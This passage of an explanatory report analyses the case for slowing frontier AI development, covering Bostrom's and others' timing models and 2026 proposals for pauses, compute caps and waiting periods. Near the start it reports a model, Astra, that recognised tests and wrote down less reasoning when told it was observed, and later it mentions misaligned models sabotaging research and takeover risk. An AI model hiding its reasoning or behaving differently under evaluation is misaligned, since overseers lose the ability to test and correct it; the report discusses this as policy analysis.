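The same reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown forever. Researchers will probably learn things from the models of 2028 that they can't learn from today's, and someone could then compare the models of 2026 to bacteria. Postponing a slowdown stops making sense when the next models are so dangerous that the extra knowledge isn't worth the risk of building them. If Amodei is right that a swarm could do enormous damage within 6–12 months, that point is close.

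Models may also become harder to study as they improve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that people who tested OpenAI's Astra found it could tell it was in a test about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If stronger models are even better at recognising tests, researchers may learn less from each month of studying them. One model is weak evidence for a trend, but it counts in favour of slowing down while models are still fairly easy to study.

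The risk also depends on what developers slow down. Safety researchers need access to the best existing models and plenty of computing power for experiments. A limit on training stronger models would let them keep both. But a rule that shut down the largest data centres, or kept outside researchers away from the most capable models, would create the shortage of research material that this argument warns about.

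### The power to enforce a slowdown

Preventing anyone from training a dangerous model requires someone to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what they are doing with them, and to have the power to stop them. The strongest objection to such a system is that it could create the same permanent concentration of power that makes AI dangerous. A government could halt private projects but exempt its own, so that its military and intelligence agencies kept improving their AI while companies, universities and the public fell behind. Licensing would also shield the leading AI companies from competition. Some of the more ambitious proposals, modelled on the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy, would put all advanced AI research under a single international body, which would be hard to resist if the wrong people took it over.

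Racing also concentrates power. Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had managed to spend what a leading model costs, and thought that three of them had achieved little with the money. If one of the other two automates its research first, a few executives could control a workforce larger and more capable than any government's. A race between countries concentrates power too. Rendall and his co-authors warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators".

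Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown* predicts that the first company with a self-improving model would stay ahead for only a month or two, because rivals would hire its staff and discover the same techniques. But that may be long enough to matter if progress has become very fast, and the column's evidence comes from before progress had become that fast.

The size of the problem depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose a limit on the largest training runs applied to every company and government, and inspectors could report violations but had no AI of their own. The inspectors would have much less power than the managers of a monopoly. Holding models back before release is more dangerous in this respect than it looks, because a company's staff would have exclusive use, for six more months, of a system more capable than anyone outside has seen. It may still be the best way to keep China from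 copying the models.

The objection also gets stronger the longer a slowdown lasts. As software improves, a developer needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. Inspectors who start by watching a few dozen enormous data centres may, after ten or twenty years, have to watch ordinary server rooms, and eventually home computers. Checks on a small number of companies would probably be enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but one that lasted for decades would need surveillance that few democracies would accept.

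### Which slowdowns do these arguments count against?

Overhang is a good reason not to stop training while chips pile up and then lift the limits overnight. It is a weak argument against a slowdown that ends in stages, provided the limits don't collapse halfway. The danger from rivals counts against an American slowdown that outlasts the American lead, but not against a shorter one, or one that China joins and both sides can verify. The need for capable models was a reason to delay a slowdown in 2023, but by late 2026 it had become one of the better reasons to begin one. Even OpenAI, when it was arguing for an early start, expected that developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

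Only one of these worries, concentration of power, applies to every enforced slowdown, even one that is joint, well-timed and gradual. It isn't a decisive argument against slowing down, because an unrestricted race could concentrate power at least as much.

The choice is hard because the remedies conflict. The United States could slow down by about six months without China's agreement and without many new controls. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, it would probably need an agreement with China. Each side would then want intrusive inspections to make sure the other wasn't cheating, and the inspectors would need more power the longer the agreement lasted.

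## How much delay would be worth its cost?

If AI can do for medicine what its developers hope, a slowdown will mean that people die whom AI would have saved. It will also postpone economic growth and any protection AI could offer against pandemics and other dangers. The delay is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer by enough to outweigh these losses.

### What a year has to achieve

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive.

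As an illustration, suppose AI would end nearly all deaths on the day it arrived, unless it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose also that only people alive today count. If the chance of catastrophe is p, launching the AI now saves a share 1 − p of them on average. By next year 0.75% of them will have died, but the chance of catastrophe will have fallen by some amount x. Waiting a year saves more people if, roughly,

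x > 0.0075 × (1 − p)

When the chance of catastrophe, p, is small, a year's delay has to lower it by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction is smaller when p is large, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Fall needed in one year (percentage points) | Share of the danger removed |
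|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the danger from AI at 1% should almost never want to wait a year, because a year's safety research would have to remove three quarters of that danger to justify the delay. But someone who puts it at 50% should wait if the research removes even a hundredth of it. Much of the disagreement about delay therefore comes from the familiar disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

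If the risk is 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, whether a delay is justified depends on how quickly safety research reduces that risk. At 0.01 a month, the slower of the two learning rates used earlier to illustrate Gan's model, a year's delay would remove 11% of the danger ahead. That would be enough to justify the delay, provided that existing models do little harm in the meantime, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

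Most people expect less from AI than the end of nearly all deaths. If it prevented only half of them, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay, when the danger is 10%, would fall from 0.68 points to about 0.3. If new treatments took ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year and lead to about a year's worth of extra deaths. That number would be lower only if something other than AI held the treatments up. Even if AI sped up biology as much as Amodei hopes, doctors would still have to test drugs on people, and companies would have to make them. If these steps were the bottleneck, and a year without better AI postponed treatments by only three months, the reduction needed would fall from 0.68 points to about 0.2.

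By the same calculation, a company that releases such an AI a month early by skipping tests benefits people alive today only if this raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many readers because his book *Superintelligence* had done more than almost any other to make people worry about AI. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count.

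His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence could advance medicine enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching causes extinction, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so people should accept any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

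His second model lets people wait while safety work lowers the danger. If they launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) × 1,400

The first term is the years they live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the AI works and the years it would give them. Here m is the yearly death rate without AI, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. The best wait is

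t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

where n is the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. Bostrom's results include these:

| Yearly fall in the danger | Initial danger 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
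| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the danger is high and safety work lowers it fairly slowly. If the danger falls very fast, a short delay removes most of it, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves too little.

These waits are too short, because the model overestimates how many people die in the first years of a delay. To give the average person 40 more years, Bostrom sets the death rate at a constant 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of about 0.75%. Most people alive are young or middle-aged, and their deaths are decades away. With the real rate, the best wait for a danger that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they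 age. If the danger starts at 5% and falls at the same speed, launching at once is still best under the formula.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. For a danger that falls by 10% a year, they change the best wait as follows:

| Assumptions | Initial danger 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
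| Also, life after AI is twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth only about 33 present ones, while 40 years are worth 18. If the choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable danger then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting matters most when safety work is slow. With an 80% danger that falls by 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 14 years to 76. It can also shorten the wait, because people who discount the future don't want to wait for a much better life.

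### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the system itself. In his scenarios, safety work in the first 1.3 years after AGI appears removes nearly half of the danger. In one scenario, safety work during the five years before AGI removes only 23%. If the danger starts at 20% in that scenario, the best pause after AGI is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to skip those five years and pause for 1.3 years after it arrives.

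This depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but nobody has observed. It also requires developers to keep a finished AGI without facing much of the danger that comes from using it. Gan's model implies, by contrast, that a very late pause can do harm because the models in use are already dangerous. AI companies use their best models for their own research well before they release them, so a pause before release wouldn't stop the use that matters most for takeoff. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible. If the ordinary death rate doubles at that point, the nine-month pause shrinks to under four months.

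His model with safety tests is a better guide to policy. People don't know how dangerous the AI is, but they can test it repeatedly, and a more dangerous AI fails more often. They should launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average wait after AGI from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the danger at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. A delay that depends on test results therefore beats any fixed delay, provided the tests are accurate and the people in charge act on the results. Accurate results are hard to get from AI systems that can detect when they are being tested.

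### Growth against extinction

Wealth is a much weaker reason than health to accept a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. In the simplest version, people can switch it off whenever they like, keep the wealth they have gained and face no further risk. They should switch it off when

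v = g/δ

where g is the yearly growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year.

Suppose growth is 10%, the risk is 1%, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. People should then stop when v has risen from 6 to 10. It rises as they get richer, because more goods add less to their lives while death takes more away. The right time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

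| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half of the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The first society accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become extremely rich. The other two stop within five years, though they face the same AI and the same yearly risk. In his summary of Jones's paper, Bostrom adds that people should accept far more risk if the AI also makes them live longer, because they are then risking life to gain more life, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra goods. Poor people have more reason than rich people to accept risk for growth, because the same percentage rise in consumption does more for them.

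Jones asks how long to run a dangerous AI. In his model, studying the AI never lowers the risk, so the model can't show what a pause for safety research would achieve.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that faster growth may make humanity safer in the long run. He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that, in the original model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, but richer people also spend more of their income on safety. The yearly danger first rises with wealth and then falls, so faster growth can get people through the worst period sooner.

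For example, suppose the dangerous period would last 50 years, with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The total risk would be about 10%. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years. Even if the yearly risk then rose to 0.3%, the total would be only about 7%.

This argument works for state hazard, which builds up over time, but not for step hazard, which people incur in full with each new system, however quickly they build it. It also holds only if wealth has time to turn into safety. Over several decades, voters can get richer, worry more and elect governments that spend more on protection, but not during a takeoff that lasts months.

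Clancy, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar comparison for science. Science has brought huge benefits in the past, and he estimates that the average dollar spent on it does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But advances in biology may soon let many more people design deadly viruses. If his model rules out extinction, faster science is still worthwhile unless the new dangers add more than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate, or about 12 million deaths a year at today's population. Both the superforecasters and the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected far fewer deaths than that.

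The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figures and thinks humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy tends to prefer, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold.

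Whether a delay is worthwhile can therefore depend on the discount rate. If welfare stays at today's level forever, someone who discounts it by 3% a year values the whole future at about 33 years of present welfare. At 1% the figure is 100 years, which is Clancy's threshold, and at 0.1% it is 1,000 years.

Clancy left AI out of his estimates because companies, not universities, drive its progress. The estimates therefore can't settle how fast AI should advance, though the same disagreements would arise over that question.

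### The dangers AI might remove

An aligned superintelligence could protect people from asteroids, pandemics and other people's weapons, so delaying it prolongs their exposure to these dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares these dangers with the danger from AI itself. McAleese guesses that an AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point.

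Using Ord's estimates, McAleese finds that natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together add only 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, about 300 times less than a year of research removes. Other new technologies are a much greater threat, with engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet adding up to about an 8% risk this century. McAleese concludes that delaying AI lowers the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats it would remove, and raises it otherwise.

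This conclusion is a useful first guess, but the yearly rates matter more than the totals. A one-year delay exposes people to one more year of the other dangers, which at 8% a century averages about 0.08 percentage points a year. Even if all of that risk fell within 20 years, it would come to about 0.4 points a year. On McAleese's figures, delay is still clearly the better choice. It would be the worse choice if alignment research is much less productive than he guessed, or if a pause leaves people with AI that can help design a virus but can't yet protect them from one.

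Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, treats the same trade-off as a question of timing. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the risk of waiting that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a danger of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, a company that wouldn't launch an AI with a 40% chance of killing everyone might launch one with a 20% chance.

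### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Including them in the one-year illustration lowers the bar for delay, because a catastrophe now destroys much more, while the deaths during the delay stay the same. Let F be the total value of future generations, measured against everyone alive today. For a small danger from AI, and with 0.09 points a year for the other dangers, the fall needed in the chance of catastrophe is about

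0.75/(1 + F) + 0.09

| Value of future generations compared with everyone alive today | Fall needed for each year of delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The same | 0.5 |
| Nine times as much | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 |

Someone who cares mostly about the distant future should therefore accept a year's delay for about a ninth of the safety gain that someone who counts only the living would need. They shouldn't wait forever, because the other dangers accumulate during the delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the classic source for this view, Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who could ever live, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper leaves that perspective for later work.

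### Where the case for speed succeeds

The person-affecting argument shows that delay does harm. Each year of delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths, and the old and the sick would die before a safer date. The argument also gives anyone who thinks safety research will eventually succeed a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban, because everyone alive today would die without the benefits of AI.

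The argument from lives saved is much weaker as a case for hurrying now, because it depends on AI bringing enormous health gains soon after it arrives, with no quicker way to get them. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that medical research could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. He imagines a treatment, available within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. Waiting fifty years for AI would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting ten does now. Governments could also exempt medical AI from a slowdown, so that fewer lives would depend on the date of AGI.

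Another objection is that a purely person-affecting view recommends gambles that almost nobody would endorse. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that earlier generations who held this view would have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and probably driven humanity extinct. By Bostrom's own numbers, a generation with 40 years left should drink a potion that has a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and otherwise kills them all. If any earlier generation had accepted such an offer, we would almost certainly not exist.

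Most people also want their children, and humanity, to outlive them. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years. Each person would give up about 112 expected years and keep 1,008. Other commenters doubted that people care that much about the distant future, pointing out that they have fewer children than ever and let climate change continue. Bostrom replied to Habryka that governments, too, spend far more on their present citizens than on later generations. But governments do spend something on later generations, whereas Bostrom's basic model gives no weight to people who don't yet exist.

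Bostrom calls the person-affecting view only one component of a more plausible ethics and says his analysis supports no particular policy. Some critics think the paper will encourage recklessness anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, older than most of the people whose interests Bostrom averages, so narrow self-interest should make him more impatient than they are.

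### Who agreed to the operation?

A patient normally decides whether to have surgery. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Bostrom's analysis leaves the date of superintelligence to a planner who counts years of life and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that someone can work out what is good for the patient without settling who should decide, and that an illegitimate process will probably decide the date anyway.

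Consent is harder here than in a hospital because one decision affects many people, whose interests differ. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the one-year rule gives different answers for different people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least nine percentage points. A healthy child with a 0.02% chance of dying this year should want to wait for a reduction of only 0.02 points. No single date can satisfy both, and averaging across people hides this conflict.

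Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left. He doubts that the young should come first on the grounds that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently did not think their lives were complete.

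Averages also ignore how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that AI kills. The calculation then gives the same result for a 10% chance that everyone dies as for the certainty that one person in ten does. Few people would let a surgeon kill one patient in ten to cure the rest, at least without asking the patients.

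People who are dying could answer that nobody asked them about the delay either. Many moral traditions hold that imposing a new danger on someone needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them. Anyone who accepts this should require more than a gain in expected years of life to justify moving fast. The principle doesn't make dying people's interests irrelevant or determine how long to delay, but it does count heavily against letting a few companies decide for everyone. A vote in the United States or a decision by the Chinese government would be more legitimate, though about four in five of the people at risk live in neither country.

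## What limits on speed have been proposed, and what would they achieve?

To slow AI down, a government could ban companies from training stronger models, either for a fixed time or until their safeguards are ready. It could also cap the computing power they use for research, or make them wait before using a new model to build the next one. Until 2026 most such proposals came from people outside the leading companies. That year the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began to propose limits too, and both companies held back some of their own work.

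### A general pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio. Setting a condition instead of a fixed period avoids the main weakness of the 2023 letter, which was that six months could pass without anyone learning how to make the next model safe. But somebody has to judge when the condition is met, and AI researchers' estimates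 of the risk are so far apart that a broad consensus could take decades.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a pause that the American government could impose with almost no preparation. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training. They could still stockpile AI-generated data for later training runs, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run models. The group saw this pause as a stopgap until officials had something better.

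The hardest part of slowing AI down is choosing when to do it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that nobody knows when the critical period will come. If a government pauses too early, he says, it freezes AI at a stage when safety work achieves little and stops learning about when the critical period is likely to be. He prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

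Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues instead, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Part of this dispute may be about China rather than pausing. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition depends on rivals.

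### What the companies proposed and did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Legg, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research, because the world currently has no means of doing it. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

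According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI then paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later that month, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each pause followed a discovery about particular models or agents, and none committed OpenAI to a slower pace in general.

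In his September essay, Amodei proposed a general slowdown in three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators, such as METR's staff, roughly the access an employee has, similar to the access some bank regulators have at the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

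President Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That autumn he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei considered some of its steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord sets no limit on speed, and it is voluntary, as Qubit's Hungarian news report *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) points out.

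On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out one by one:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
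- A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines the models. Officials can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the danger to the public is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- A company waits 60–90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Officials can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

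Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that it is well short of the 60–90 days he wants for everyone.

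### Safeguards before the next level

A capability threshold lets a company go as fast as it likes until its model can do something dangerous. The companies' "if-then" commitments work this way. In an example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to delay the model until it had made sure that customers couldn't easily get that help.

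The rule works only if somebody sets the threshold and the safeguards in advance and keeps to them, and companies have been free to change both. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 under third-level protections, the policy then in force had only broad capability thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old scheme. The revision may have been sensible, but a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can change it before having to keep it.

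On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that the leading companies agree not to exceed a set level of capability until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning. He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The average of −ln p over the text is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better prediction.

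The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own values, measured on unpublished company code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the typical probability that each model gives to the right continuation:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
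| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have evidently come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

Qubit says perplexity is attractive partly because companies find it hard to inflate, whereas they can train a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks. But a company trying to stay below a ceiling would no longer want a better score. It could stop improving prediction and put more work into reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and wants to use other measurements as well. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI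 Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he hadn't specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, and that no other company had publicly agreed to the idea.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Its reason, unusual in this debate, is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit would therefore remain after researchers had solved alignment, but would rise as people became more capable and gained confidence in safety methods. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has not specified a number or a date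 for the limit.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the danger than the capability. In August it suggested that independent assessors inside each company estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming month leads to an irreversible AI takeover, with a legal maximum of about 1%. That figure comes from the group's goal of cutting the total risk from 75% to 40%. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or just under 0.01 per company per month when spread over three companies and 18 months. Converted to an hourly rate, the 1% maximum is about 14,000 times the limit that American aviation rules set for a catastrophic failure in flight.

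The great advantage of a risk limit is that a company can meet it by becoming safer instead of slowing down, for example by using a less efficient design that people can monitor. But the limit depends entirely on risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well. By December the group opposed relying on risk limits for now, and Lifland preferred caps on computing power to the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle.

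### Less computing power for research

It is easier for an auditor to count chips than to measure how dangerous an AI system is. The AI Futures Project proposed that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data and buying AI-generated data from others. Otherwise, computing power counted as customer service could be used for their research.

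Anyone proposing a cap on computing power has to guess how much AI progress depends on it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple way to estimate this. It assumes that an AI model's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, steady progress in algorithms requires steady growth in computing power. Halving that growth slows both sources of progress, so the time horizon grows half as fast. At the recent doubling time of about four months, a tenfold rise takes 13 months, but it would take 27 with half the growth in computing power.

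This result assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips, which is the possibility that worries people most. If it can, slower growth in chips won't stop the acceleration. A cap on the share of chips that companies may use for research would still help, because it would limit both the number of AIs doing research and the experiments they can run.

The AI Futures Project found that a fixed share also gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, whereas extra months are worth more late in the takeoff. felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on all research computing, backed by a limit on single training runs, to guard against dangers that can appear suddenly, such as misalignment. Below the cap, a progressive tax would slow research in proportion to harms that grow gradually, such as disruption to society.

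### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. He doesn't object to using models for routine chores such as filtering data, which AI companies have long done.

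The company isn't idle while it waits, because it can go on using its previous model. Suppose research goes at speed a with the old model and b with the new one. A wait of L days then costs roughly

L × (1 − a/b)

days of progress. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 60-day wait costs about five days. If it doubles the speed of research the wait costs 30 days, and if it makes research ten times faster it costs 54. So the rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and takes hold as the feedback loop gets stronger.

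This helps when people disagree about takeoff, because someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development can accept the rule, expecting it to slow almost nothing. The AI Futures Project favours waits partly for this reason, and in August it suggested nine months. Companies would probably release a model to the public before using it for research, so outsiders would see what it could do. A misaligned model would also have to wait longer for its first chance to sabotage research or shape its successor.

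Lifland estimated how much time Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposed law would gain, using the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of how better AI speeds up AI research. The group compares when the simulated milestones arrive with and without these limits.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
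| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the simulation because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run finally starts, it can use whatever the company has learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

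These figures are very uncertain, and the order of the measures in the table is more trustworthy than the number of days. Each figure is the middle of a wide range, which reflects only the uncertainty that the group built into its model. METR's estimate in November was unexpected under that model. The estimates for the 60–90 day wait also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei wants it to apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by improving a model in many steps, each too small to count.

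Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the extra time would reduce the risk. In his racing scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75%, lengthening every company's takeoff by a month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 at first, and by less as the delay grows. If the legal wait lengthened takeoff by 3.5–5 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 62–67% at best. A 14-day wait at every company would lower it to about 73%, and two or three days would lower it by at most a fifth of a percentage point. All these results depend on the scenario's invented inputs.

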